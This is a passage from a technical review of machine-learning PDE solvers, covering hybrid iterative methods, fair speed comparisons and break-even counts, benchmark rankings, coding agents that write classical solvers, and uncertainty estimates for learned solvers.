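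The drawback is the number of solver runs. With 100 initial candidates and 50 new ones in each of 99 further rounds, training takes 5,050 runs. That is 5,050 core hours if each run takes one hour on one processor core, and far more for an unsteady three-dimensional flow. To reduce the number of runs, Fang and colleagues fit a statistical model that predicts each candidate's error and how uncertain that prediction is. They run the flow solver only for candidates whose predicted error is low or uncertain. They report comparable accuracy with substantially less computation in one- and two-dimensional flows. The finished solver contains only the formula, which an engineer can read.

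NeuralGCM, from *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), applies the idea to the whole atmosphere. A classical program, the dynamical core, solves the equations for large-scale air motion and heat. A network predicts the effects of clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion, one vertical column of air at a time. Evaluating the network takes about 1.5 times as much computation as one step of the core.

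NeuralGCM's core is differentiable, so its network can be trained through the solver. Training only needs a measurable output, which helps because nobody can measure the terms the network supplies everywhere in the atmosphere. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) describes versions trained on satellite observations of rainfall, with training forecasts lengthened from 6 hours to 5 days. Rainfall was a useful target because both classical models and reconstructions of past weather represent it poorly. The team had to modify the model to keep it stable and physically consistent.

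*Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses NeuralGCM to forecast how active a cyclone season will be. NeuralGCM's core solves the equations of motion for any storm, but the learned component estimates the heat released by the storm's clouds. A cyclone stronger than any in the training data therefore remains a difficult case.

### Speeding up an iterative method

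Solvers spend much of their time on large systems of equations such as the one for pressure. For a linear system Au = f, where A is a matrix and u lists the unknown values, an iterative method starts from a guess and computes the residual r = f − Au. It then uses r to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until r is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

A network can supply the first guess or the improvements to it while the program still computes the residual r from the matrix A. If the network is poor, the method takes more iterations or never finishes, but when it does stop, the answer meets the same tolerance as it would have without the network. This is a stronger guarantee than a learned correction or closure can provide.

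The guarantee covers only the algebra, so errors from the grid and the turbulence model remain. A nonlinear system may also have several solutions, and the first guess can determine which one the solver finds. *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (2026) examines methods that start from a network's prediction and reduce the residual of the PDE. As with PINNs, low residuals did not always come with better accuracy. Corrections that linearize the equation around the current guess can also become unreliable when that guess is far from the solution.

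Meng, Zhao and Heinlein (2026), in *An overview of machine learning-enhanced iterative methods*, consider a learned first guess low-risk because the network runs once and the solver needs no changes. The guess generally doesn't change the later rate of convergence, so it saves a smaller share of the work when the tolerance is tighter. Suppose the residual falls tenfold every 20 iterations and the network's guess starts with a residual 100 times smaller than a guess of zero. The network's guess then saves 40 iterations, which is two thirds of the work at a tolerance of 0.001 but only a fifth at 10⁻¹⁰.

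The training goal also matters. Um and colleagues used networks to provide the initial guess for the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative method, on pressure problems. Without a network, the method took 122 iterations on average. A network trained to make the residual of its guess small reduced this to 79, and one trained through the solver's iterations reduced it to 30. The first network left small errors near the boundaries, which affected the whole solution and took many iterations to remove.

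Many studies compare a learned guess with a guess of zero. In an unsteady flow, the pressure from the previous time step is usually a much better guess, and it takes no extra computation. Meng and colleagues say it is still unclear whether learned guesses reliably beat such classical choices.

A preconditioner is a matrix M that resembles A but is easy to invert. The method then solves M⁻¹Au = M⁻¹f, which has the same solution as the original system, and usually converges faster. A network can estimate A⁻¹r, but the ordinary conjugate gradient method requires the estimate to be a linear function of r, and a network's output generally isn't. Variants that allow nonlinear preconditioners need more memory. Alternatively, the network can predict the entries of a triangular matrix L, with M set to LLᵀ. As long as the diagonal entries of L are not zero, M then has the properties the method needs,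 however bad the prediction is. Meng and colleagues find that learned preconditioners may take more iterations and more time than classical ones on small systems. They may do better on large systems, where the time saved also has to make up for the time spent on training.

### HINTS

HINTS, from Zhang, Kahana and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Iterative Numerical Transferable Solver (HINTS) for PDEs*, alternates a DeepONet with relaxation, one of the oldest iterative methods. A relaxation step changes each unknown in proportion to the residual at its own grid point:

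new uᵢ = uᵢ + ω rᵢ/Aᵢᵢ

Here Aᵢᵢ is the diagonal entry of A, and ω is 2/3 in one dimension. For −u″ = f on a grid of 30 intervals, each step multiplies an error of the form sin(jπx) by

1 − (2/3)(1 − cos(jπ/30))

For j = 10 this is 0.667, so 24 steps leave 0.006% of the error. For j = 1 it is 0.996, so 24 steps leave 92% and 400 steps still leave 23%. Relaxation therefore removes smooth errors much more slowly than rough ones.

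Unlike relaxation, the DeepONet works better on smooth errors than on rough ones. It estimates the correction to u from the current residual and the coefficient in the equation. In one test, it reduced errors made of the seven smoothest waves, but it could not reduce rougher ones and turned them into new smooth errors. HINTS therefore uses the network for one step in 25 and relaxation for the other 24. Before the network runs again, those 24 steps shrink the eighth wave to 0.25% of its size and generally shrink rougher waves further.

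This alternation lets a mediocre network produce a very accurate answer. If the network removes 99% of the smoothest error each time, a cycle of 25 steps leaves 0.92% of it, and eight cycles, or 200 steps, leave 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of it. This works only if the network is as accurate on tiny residuals as on large ones, so the program rescales the residual before passing it to the network.

On a Poisson problem with a varying coefficient, relaxation alone had an error of about 10⁻² after 400 iterations. When the DeepONet supplied only the first guess, the error was about 10⁻⁴. HINTS reached an error of about 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of the computer's arithmetic, in roughly 200 iterations.

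However, multigrid is a much better classical method for this problem, and it needs no training. It transfers smooth errors to coarser grids, where they span fewer points and relaxation removes them quickly. The evidence for HINTS is stronger on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency, because relaxation can make smooth errors grow on that equation. On a 64 × 64 grid, Zhang and colleagues found that classical multigrid diverged, while multigrid combined with the DeepONet converged in about three cycles. Huang and colleagues cite a later result with more than a million unknowns, in which a method using this combination as a preconditioner ran faster than a standard multigrid library. However, the library ran on its default settings, and multigrid is known to perform poorly on equations of this type.

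### False fixed points and the classical fallback

Some programs stop when u no longer changes, which is risky with a hybrid solver. In *Are Deep Learning Based Hybrid PDE Solvers Reliable?*, Wu, van Beek and colleagues (2026) ran HINTS on a diffusion problem with 801 grid points, using a network trained on 31 points. The change per cycle fell to about 0.0001 and stayed there, while the residual remained at about 10. A program that checked only the change could have accepted this answer. Wu and colleagues call such a state a false fixed point.

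On the finer grid, some errors fall between those that relaxation can remove and those that the network can remove. In the 30-interval example above, 19 relaxation steps leave about 1% of the eighth wave. On 800 intervals they leave 99.4%, because the wave changes very little from one grid point to the next. If the network cannot reduce that wave either, the solution barely changes between iterations even though it is still wrong.

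Wu and colleagues tested a remedy based on Anderson acceleration, a classical technique that combines the results of the last few cycles using weights that add up to one. The standard version chooses weights that minimize the combined change, so it can lead to a false fixed point. Their version instead minimizes the combined residual f − Au. On a Helmholtz problem with 801 points, HINTS stalled near 10⁻² with the standard version and reached 10⁻¹⁰ with the new one. Training through the solver helped much less than it had in the wake flow. It took 11 times as long as ordinary training and made HINTS converge only 16% to 17% faster.

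The update rule can also rule out false fixed points. *Learning Neural PDE Solvers with Convergence Guarantees* (2019) starts from a classical step Φ and uses

new u = Φ(u) + H(Φ(u) − u)

where H is a learned linear map that leaves the boundary values unchanged. At the true solution of the discrete equations, Φ(u) equals u, so the learned term is zero and the solver stays there. If the iteration converges from every starting point, it can have only one fixed point, which must be this solution. Learned updates that are nonlinear generally have no such guarantee, and Meng and colleagues note that some have stalled on unfamiliar problems.

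Huang and colleagues ask for three safeguards in learned iterative solvers: a stopping rule based on the residual, a classical fallback and a comparison with strong multigrid. With a fallback, if the residual stops falling, the program switches the network off and continues with a classical method from the best answer so far. The user loses only the time used before the switch. A learned correction or closure is harder to protect this way, because a program can detect energy blowing up but has no similar signal for a plausible flow with the wrong drag.

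Even so, Huang and colleagues rank learned iterative solvers last by strength of evidence, behind physics-informed operators. They put learned discretisation and correction first, because these methods keep a stable classical core, conservation and stability tests can expose their failures, and published studies report speed-ups at matched accuracy. This ranking is compatible with the guarantee that the residual provides, because a residual check guards against a wrong answer but does not show that the network saves time. Wu and colleagues tested HINTS on small problems in one and two dimensions, and classical elimination solves the one-dimensional systems in a single pass.

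## Speed compared at equal accuracy and full cost

A classical solver runs faster if the user accepts a larger error, and a network needs data and training before it can produce its first solution. Many published claims of speed-ups leave out one or both of these facts.

### Two rules for a fair comparison

McGreivy and Hakim (2024) propose two rules in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. The network and the classical solver should be compared at equal accuracy or equal run time, and the classical method should be one that is efficient for the problem.

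The classical solver's finest run on the heated rod needs 80 times as many updates as its coarsest. Without the first rule, which requires equal accuracy, the coarsest run would therefore count as an 80-fold speed-up, even though the solver is the same. Um and colleagues broke this rule when they reported a 68-fold speed-up for a three-dimensional wake.

*AutoPDE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second rule with a simulation of a slotted disk carried once around a circle by a rotating flow, so the exact final state is the same as the initial one. A first-order scheme on a 96 × 96 grid had an error of 119%. Refining the grid to 256 × 256 took about 18 times as long and only reduced the error to 95%. A fifth-order scheme had an error of 46% on the 96 × 96 grid. A network could easily beat the first-order scheme at equal accuracy, but we would learn very little about the network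 from that comparison.

### The review and the ten re-tests

McGreivy and Hakim looked for papers up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a classical solver. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. By their assessment, 60 of the 76 (79%) broke at least one of the rules, two were doubtful, and 14 were fair. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains.

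Some of these verdicts required judgement, especially about which classical methods count as efficient, so McGreivy and Hakim emailed every paper's authors. They received 15 replies about 23 papers. Six of the replies disagreed with their verdicts, and they changed six entries as a result.

They also repeated ten of the comparisons against stronger classical solvers. The table gives eight of them.

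| Learned method | Problem | Original result | Result against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier operator | Navier-Stokes, 2D | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Physics-informed Fourier operator | Navier-Stokes, 2D | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Learned derivative weights | Burgers, 1D | 4–8 times fewer unknowns | 2–4 times fewer unknowns |
| Learned interpolation | Navier-Stokes, 2D | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
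| DeepONet | Advection, 1D | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | Burgers, 1D | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned iterative solver | Poisson, 2D | faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Message-passing network | Burgers and waves, 1D | much faster | 1,000 times slower |

The other two methods also went from faster to slower, so the classical solver won seven of the ten re-tests.

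Most of the Fourier operator's original speed advantage came from comparing it with an unnecessarily accurate solver. McGreivy and Hakim used a discontinuous Galerkin method, which represents the solution by a separate polynomial in each cell, and needed only 7 × 7 cells to match the network's accuracy. The network was still 7 times faster, but it ran on a graphics card and the classical solver ran on a laptop processor. The finite-difference solver originally compared with DeepONet took 9 milliseconds on a 100 × 100 grid, while a discontinuous Galerkin solver with 13 cells reached similar accuracy in 0.06 milliseconds.

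Kochkov and colleagues followed the first rule but not the second. They compared their learned interpolation with a finite-volume solver, but a spectral method is over 80 times faster than that solver on the same problem. This result is for a periodic box, where spectral methods work best. Spectral methods are harder to use in flows with walls or obstacles, so the result doesn't show that learned interpolation would be slower there.

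McGreivy and Hakim mainly chose highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems in simple regions. Classical solvers are fastest on such problems, so the seven losses out of ten are not an estimate for the whole field.

### Missing negative results

Only four of the 82 papers reported that machine learning performed worse than the classical solver. McGreivy and Hakim also classified the abstracts of 232 papers that cite Kochkov and colleagues. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. McGreivy and Hakim also found papers that gave run times for some equations but not for others, and three papers whose abstracts made comparisons with a weaker classical baseline than their results sections did.

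They then took 60 papers that use PINNs on fluid problems, where PINNs are generally much slower than classical solvers. These papers' own authors must have known this, because they had computed the reference solutions themselves. Yet only 5 of the 60 abstracts mentioned speed relative to a classical solver, whereas 61 of the 76 abstracts that claimed a win did.

Part of this contrast comes from how McGreivy and Hakim selected the papers. The 76 papers had to include a speed comparison, while the PINN papers only had to report accuracy. The two authors call their findings evidence of reporting bias, not proof. Even so, it would be surprising if 93% of fair attempts to beat mature solvers had succeeded.

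The review leaves out much of what engineers use. It excludes RANS and large-eddy simulation, weather models, Darcy flow, inverse problems, reduced-order models and networks that predict only a summary quantity such as drag. It also excludes PINNs, because McGreivy and Hakim considered their slowness well established.

### Speed per use when preparation is free

Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared a modified Fourier operator with a suitable classical solver on three problems. They followed both rules but deliberately ignored the time needed for data and training, so their results show how fast a network can be for someone who will use it an unlimited number of times.

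On Darcy flow, the operator was slightly faster than multigrid on a CPU and roughly ten times faster again on a graphics card, if an error of about 1% or more was acceptable. Although the operator performed far more arithmetic than multigrid, it was faster because most of that arithmetic was large matrix products, which modern chips handle efficiently.

On two-dimensional Navier-Stokes flow, the operator was about ten times faster than a spectral solver. It covers one unit of time in a single step, while the spectral solver on a 64 × 64 grid takes 128 steps. Those steps must run in order, so extra processors cannot reduce their number. The tenfold speedup is close to the factor of 7 that McGreivy and Hakim found with a different classical method.

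The third problem was the pressure on the surface of a car. The operator's average error was 12% to 13.5%. OpenFOAM, solving the RANS equations, had an error of 26% after 9 minutes on 4 processor cores with a small mesh, and 12% after 31 minutes on 256 cores with a mesh of 22 million cells. The operator was much faster at similar accuracy because it predicts only the surface pressure, not the flow around the car. The comparison is approximate, since Huang and Stuart measured OpenFOAM's error against their own longer runs and the operator's against an existing data set. The times also exclude mesh generation. Including it would probably increase the operator's advantage, because the operator needs no mesh of the surrounding air.

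None of the operators could match the accuracy of a well-resolved classical solution. On Darcy flow, increasing the number of training solutions from 1,000 to 8,000 reduced the error only from 0.92% to 0.49%, and a much larger network reached 0.47%. A multigrid solver can reach a much lower error with a finer grid.

### The break-even count

Most users do not have an unlimited number of problems to solve, so preparation time matters. Let D be the time needed to generate the training data and T the time needed for training. Let c be the time for one classical solution at the network's accuracy, and s the time for one use of the network. After N uses, the network has taken D + T + Ns in total, and the classical solver would have taken Nc. The two are equal at

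N* = (D + T)/(c − s)

This is the break-even query count, which McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting with every speed claim. If s is larger than c, the network never breaks even.

If the training data consist of n classical solutions, each taking at least c to compute, then D is at least nc, and the formula implies that N* is larger than n. A network trained on 1,000 such solutions therefore has to replace more than 1,000 others before it saves any time, however fast it is.

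Huang and colleagues applied the formula to the original Fourier operator paper, which includes an inverse problem requiring 30,000 flow simulations. The operator took 0.005 seconds per simulation and the classical solver took 2.2 seconds, making the operator 440 times faster. Data generation and training took about 12 hours.

- The classical solver needs 30,000 × 2.2 seconds, or 18.3 hours.
- The operator needs 12 hours plus 30,000 × 0.005 seconds, or 12.04 hours.
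- The overall speed-up is about 1.5, and the break-even count is 43,200/2.195, or about 20,000.

For 10,000 simulations, the classical solver would have finished in half the time the operator needed, including preparation. Even if the operator had run instantly after the same preparation, the break-even count would hardly have changed, because all 30,000 runs took only 2.5 minutes.

This calculation also depends on 2.2 seconds being a fair time for the classical solver. If the operator were 7 times faster, as in the re-test, an equally accurate classical solution would take 0.035 seconds, and the operator would break even only after 1.4 million uses.

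A faster network helps if it also trains faster. Training consists mainly of running the network many times on each example, so Huang and colleagues write the training time T as E × n × s, where E is the training effort per example, measured in runs of the network, n is the number of examples, and s is the time per run. In their experiments, E was between 360 and 1,310. Searching for good settings multiplies the training time by the number of attempts, and papers rarely include this extra time.

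### Measured counts for Darcy flow

Huang and colleagues measured all the terms of the formula for Darcy flow. They ran the Fourier operator on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card and a multigrid finite-volume solver on one core of a desktop processor. For each trained operator, they chose the coarsest grid on which the solver was at least as accurate. The table gives the results for operators trained on 1,000 solutions, which had errors of 0.58% to 0.78%.

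| Grid | Operator, per use | Classical solver, same grid | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 0.68 ms | 8.9 ms | 31,000 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.78 ms | 24 ms | 34,000 |
| 256 × 256 | 2.6 ms | 101 ms | 150,000 |
| 512 × 512 | about 9.6 ms | 437 ms | 920,000 |

In the first row, generating 1,000 solutions took about 9 seconds and training took about 245 seconds, for a total of about 254 seconds. Each use then saved 8.2 milliseconds, so it took about 31,000 uses to save that much time.

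No operator with an error below 1% broke even sooner than this. Reaching an error of about 5% took much less computation, with 100 training solutions and 5,600 uses needed to break even on the coarsest grid.

In the last row, the operator is at most 2.5 times faster than an equally accurate classical solver, although it is 45 times faster than the classical solver on the same grid. The same-grid comparison is misleading because a finer grid makes the operator slower without making it more accurate. A classical solution on a much coarser grid is just as accurate and takes at most 24 milliseconds. With 500 or fewer training solutions on this grid, the operator was slower than the equally accurate classical solver, so it never broke even.

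The study covers one two-dimensional equation that takes little computation to solve. Timing a single processor core against a graphics card favours the operator. Huang and colleagues did not tune the operator's settings; tuning them would probably have reduced its error but lengthened its preparation. The absolute times are short, and the operator in the first row took only about four minutes to prepare.

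A network compares worst with a classical method when the classical solution is already very fast. Huang and colleagues also re-ran a network that learns a Green's function, on a heat problem with 47 unknowns, and training it took as long as computing 5.7 million classical solutions. *KernelOnet* (2026) reports one set of tests in which the network made up for its training time after a few hundred to two thousand uses when the classical solution was slow. In the same tests, it never did so when a classical method could prepare its matrix in advance and then answer in 0.005 to 0.3 milliseconds.

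### The reduced basis as a competitor

The formula also applies to reduced-order models, which need past solutions too. A reduced basis method is a reduced-order model that can, in favourable cases, calculate an error bound for every answer. It works best when the solver's matrix is a sum of a few fixed matrices. Suppose a plate consists of four blocks and only their conductivities μ₁ to μ₄ vary. Then

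A = μ₁A₁ + μ₂A₂ + μ₃A₃ + μ₄A₄

A program can project the four matrices onto 30 basis shapes in advance. For each new set of conductivities, it then adds four 30 × 30 matrices and solves for 30 weights, without returning to the full grid.

Huang and colleagues estimate that a reduced-basis model takes roughly as long to prepare as 1,000 classical solutions, and that each use takes a thousandth as long as one classical solution. For a neural operator, they estimate that preparation takes as long as 1,000 to 10,000 classical solutions and each use takes a hundredth as long as one. These figures are rough, but the reduced basis is the method that neural operators need to outperform on problems of this kind.

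Darcy flow with an irregular pattern of two materials is not of this kind, because describing the pattern to within 1% takes about 1,900 fixed shapes. The program therefore has to rebuild the full matrix for every new pattern, which takes 5% to 6% of the time of a classical solution and limits the speed-up to a factor of about 20. Matching the neural operator's accuracy also takes 500 to 1,000 past solutions, about as many as the operator needs for training. The main classical competitor to neural operators thus does badly on this problem, which is their standard test. An engineer whose problem has only a few varying parameters should expect a different result.

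### When a network pays off

Most of the break-even counts above come from equations that a classical solver handles in milliseconds, and few engineers need a faster way to solve those. In *Breakeven complexity*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) measured how the count changes as problems get harder. They ran the networks and the classical solvers on the same type of graphics card, and coarsened the classical solver until its error matched the network's. The table gives their results for an improved Fourier operator with the largest training budget.

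| Problem | One full simulation | Preparation | Error | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, 1D | 0.0004 s | 18 hours | 0.17% | never |
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, 2D | 0.07 s | 18 hours | 0.18% | 7.3 million |
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, 3D | 2.7 s | 18 hours | 0.20% | 94,000 |
| Navier-Stokes in a periodic box, 2D | 0.04 s | 18 hours | 0.14% | 1.6 million |
| Flow past several obstacles, 2D | 137 s | 117 hours | 11% | 3,100 |

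The first three rows are the best evidence in favour of networks. Going from two dimensions to three slowed the classical solver a lot and the network only a little, at almost the same error, and the count fell about 78-fold. The larger counts also result partly from the large budget. For the Navier-Stokes problem, 17 minutes of preparation gave an error of 0.73% and a count of 32,000.

The result for flow past obstacles is less convincing. When Zhang and colleagues split the flows by Reynolds number, the number of runs needed to break even fell from 8,800 at the lowest values to 2,500 at the highest, but the error rose from 0.4% to 28%. A network with a 28% error may be useless even if it breaks even quickly. The classical solver's error also rose sharply when they coarsened it enough to run just 10% faster. One likely reason is that a slight delay in the vortices produces a large error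 at each point. An engineer who only wants the average drag may not care about that delay and could use a coarser, faster classical run.

The case for a network is stronger when suitable training data already exist. Huang and Stuart trained their car model on 4,000 simulations from a public data set of 8,000 car designs. Judging by the run times of their own reference simulations, producing those 4,000 would take about 1.8 million core-hours. If they had to be run from scratch, the network would save computing time only after replacing about 14,000 OpenFOAM runs of similar accuracy. Someone who downloads them only has to make up for the training time. Existing data help most when each simulation takes a lot of computing time. They would have helped less in the Darcy study, where data generation was only 3% of the preparation.

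Some tasks, such as estimating the probability of a rare failure or fitting an uncertain model to measurements, can take tens of thousands of simulations. A team may also use the same network for years.

The break-even count does not apply when an answer is needed immediately. A controller that must react within a tenth of a second cannot wait two minutes for a simulation, even if the simulation would take less computing time overall. The choice then depends on whether the network is faster than any classical solver of acceptable accuracy. At moderate accuracy, it was faster in all three of Huang and Stuart's tests.

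Design is another strong case for neural networks. Automatic differentiation of a network gives the slopes of drag with respect to hundreds of shape parameters in about the time of a few predictions. The adjoint method also gives these slopes, but it needs an additional simulation at every design step. But the network's slopes have to be accurate, and small errors in a prediction can mean large errors in its slopes. When Wei and colleagues used an ordinary U-Net to guide the design of fluidic chips, the designs did not improve significantly.

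### Benchmark suites and unstable rankings

Engineers who have decided to use a network usually choose one with the help of benchmark suites. PDEBench covers a broad range of time-dependent equations. CFDBench contains flows with varying boundary conditions, fluid properties and shapes. APEBench tests rollouts, and PINNacle compares variants of PINNs.

Huang and colleagues used the published results of these suites to check whether the same methods consistently perform best. They calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every task and 0 if the rankings do not agree at all.

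| Suite | Methods compared | Kendall's W | Tasks on which the Fourier operator beats the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDEBench | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| CFDBench | 7 | 0.32 | 43% |
| APEBench | 5 | 0.15 | 20% |
| PINNacle | 11 | 0.10 | |

PDEBench's perfect agreement is weak evidence because its main table compares only three very different methods. On PINNacle, eight of the eleven variants won at least one of the 18 tasks, but only one beat an ordinary PINN on average with 95% confidence, and only by about 20%. So a new method can look like the best available if its developers, even honest ones, test it on a suite that favors it.

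The training budget can also change how networks rank. Poseidon is a family of three networks trained in advance on many flows. Its developers had reported that the largest was far better than the smallest. When Zhang and colleagues gave all three the same time for data and further training, the largest had the highest error on every problem except flow past obstacles.

According to Huang and colleagues, no benchmark suite combines strong classical solvers, reduced-order models and tests outside the training range. The suites can help shortlist networks, but they cannot show whether a network is a better choice than a classical solver.

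### Classical solvers written by coding agents

McGreivy and Hakim blame weak baselines partly on a lack of expertise, because choosing an efficient method for a given equation is hard even for specialists. In 2026, several groups used language models to choose the method and write the solver.

In *AutoNumerics*, Du, Sun and Yang (2026) built a system of agents based on the language model GPT-4.1. The agents take a description of the problem in ordinary language, propose ten numerical schemes and implement the best five. They debug each program on a coarse grid before running it on a fine one. On five standard test problems, the resulting solvers had much smaller errors than every neural network in the comparison. The error for Burgers' equation was 0.0018%, compared with 0.78% for the Fourier neural operator. For compressible Navier-Stokes flow, it was 0.018%, compared with 0.45% for the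 best network.

Du and colleagues compared accuracy, not speed. They took the networks' errors from an earlier paper and did not match run times. Each of their solvers could run for up to two minutes, while a trained network usually produces a solution in a fraction of a second. Their error for Darcy flow, 5 × 10⁻¹³, is far smaller than any practical grid would allow, so it probably measures agreement with a reference solution from the same discrete equations. The agents also failed on some problems, with errors of 61% on a fourth-order equation and 98% on a five-dimensional one.

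Dong and colleagues set a harder test, in which an agent's solver passes only if its error and run time both stay within limits set relative to a reference solver. Their agent must state its numerical method before writing any code, and it revises that choice if the solver fails. It passed 54.5% of 191 cases with both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.1, while the best competing agent passed 40.3%. On the Navier-Stokes cases, it passed 46% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 36% with GPT 5.1. Newer language models have appeared since, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now.

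Agents may also strengthen the other classical competitor, reduced-order solvers. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes an agent that builds these solvers for families of problems. If such tools become reliable, developers of neural solvers will find it much easier to test against an efficient classical method, and fewer of the large speed-ups are likely to remain.

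## Estimates of a learned solver's uncertainty

A designer who gets a drag coefficient of 0.30 from a network needs to know whether the right value could be 0.35. A proved error bound would answer this for the individual case, but such bounds exist mainly for simple equations. For most flows the alternative is an error bar, such as 0.30 ± 0.02 at the 90% level. If error bars at this level work as intended, they contain the right value in 90 of every 100 cases on average, but they do not show which cases they miss. The proportion of cases in which error bars contain the right value is called their coverage.

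"Right" here means equal to the reference solution, so an error bar leaves out the errors of any turbulence model behind that solution.

### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

The simplest way to estimate uncertainty is to train several copies of the same network, often five, from different random starting parameters. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the standard deviation is the estimate of its uncertainty. This method is called a deep ensemble, and with five networks it takes about five times as much training as a single network.

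The spread measures how much the networks disagree. Write the output of network i as

true value + b + eᵢ

where b is the error that all the networks share and eᵢ is the part that differs between them. The spread depends only on the eᵢ. The shared error b comes from what the networks have in common, such as their training data, design and inputs. Take five networks that learn from the rods with diffusivities 1 and 2 but receive only the starting temperature. They would agree almost perfectly on the average of the two answers, and all five would be wrong by 0.117 for every rod.

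A Bayesian network has a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single value. Training updates these distributions, and the program then makes many predictions with parameters drawn from them. The exact update takes too much computation for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Dropout, the approximation that needs the least computation, randomly switches off parts of the network on each run, and the spread of the predictions over perhaps 20 runs is the uncertainty estimate. The sampled networks share their training data, so their predictions can be close together and still wrong, as in an ensemble.

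*Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2025) measured the coverage of such error bars for Fourier operators. The bars extended two standard deviations on each side, which should give about 95% coverage. Each cell of the table gives the coverage for initial states from the training range, then for those from a different range.

| Method | Waves | Navier-Stokes, 2D | Magnetised plasma |
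|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 97% → 90% | 82% → 44% | 41% → 17% |
| Deep ensemble | 98% → 83% | 91% → 31% | 78% → 40% |
| Bayesian network | 97% → 92% | 90% → 85% | 90% → 62% |

On Navier-Stokes flow, the ensemble's error rose about 30-fold outside the training range, but its spread did not increase in proportion. The Bayesian network maintained its coverage better, but only because it was inaccurate everywhere and had correspondingly wide error bars. Even on flows within the training range, its error was 66 times that of an ordinary network.

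### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of the error bars by checking the network on cases it was not trained on, for example 99 cases with a target of 90% coverage.

1. Run the network and a classical solver on 99 cases that played no part in training.
2. Record the network's error in each case, for example in the drag.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest as the margin q.
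4. For each new case, report the network's prediction plus or minus q.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its unknown error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors from smallest to largest. The error is no larger than q if it takes one of the first 90 places, which has a probability of 90%.

With n cases and a target of 1 − α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If k is larger than n, the margin is infinite. A finite margin therefore requires at least 9 cases for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target.

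The argument holds for any network, though a poor one gets a wide margin. It requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the 100 cases carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same rule to PINNs, using points where the solution is already known as calibration cases. Many users of PINNs have no such points.

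### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is an average over new cases and over the possible choices of calibration cases. Suppose air follows the surface of 90% of the wings in use and separates from the other 10%. A margin wide enough for every attached flow but too narrow for every separated one covers exactly 90% of cases. Calibrating on more cases would not fix this. Wang, Gang and Deng (2026) note in *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* that exact coverage for each individual input is generally impossible without assumptions about the data, unless the intervals are trivially wide.

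A predicted field has an error at each of thousands of grid points, so a guarantee for it can take several forms. The weakest is that the error bars contain 90% of the values, averaged over all cases and points, which allows them to miss the same thin layer at the wall in every case. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (Stent and Boullé, 2026) guarantees that in at least 90% of cases the bars contain the solution at 90% or more of the grid points. The strictest form covers every point in 90% of cases, and its margin comes from the largest error in each field. An engineer who needs only the drag can avoid choosing among these forms by calibrating on the drag directly.

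A constant margin is equally wide in still air and in a vortex, where the flow is harder to predict. Many methods therefore divide each error by a local estimate of difficulty, σ, before sorting, and report the prediction ± qσ. A bad choice of σ preserves coverage but can make the bars too wide to be useful. Wang, Gang and Deng compared five choices on two-dimensional Navier-Stokes flow, using 200 calibration cases and requiring all 40,960 values in a prediction to lie within the bars. Coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of the 90% target for all five, but their average half-widths differed greatly.

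| Source of σ | Half-width, 90% target | Half-width, 98% target |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a network trained on noisy solutions | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| None (constant margin) | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Laplace approximation, a Bayesian method | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Dropout | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| Separate network that predicts the error | 8.0 | 27.2 |

Three of the four estimates of local difficulty did worse than using no estimate. The separate network was at a disadvantage because training it left the main network with only half of the 800 training flows. In the best method, which Wang and colleagues propose, σ is close to zero wherever the two networks happen to agree almost exactly, so dividing by σ makes even a small error huge. Averaging σ over neighbouring points prevents this. Without averaging, the half-width at a 96% target rose from 3.8 to 84.

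### Few calibration cases

An engineer calibrates once, on one set of cases, so the resulting margin's coverage may be above or below 90%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) examines how large the difference can be. Over repeated calibrations, coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For a 90% target, its standard deviation is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 cases and 3 points with 100. With 100 cases, about 46% of calibrations give coverage below 90%, and about 10% give coverage below 86%. With 19 cases, about 8% give coverage below 80%.

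Stent and Boullé checked this distribution for Darcy flow by re-drawing the calibration and test cases 3,000 times, and the measured coverage matched it closely. Using more grid points does not help, because each field counts as one case. A 64 × 64 field contains 4,096 errors, but they all come from one simulation and tend to be large or small together.

Adding calibration cases can take a lot of computing time. The car simulations used for Huang and Stuart's network took about 450 core-hours each, so 100 of them for calibration would take about 45,000 core-hours, and none of them could be used for training.

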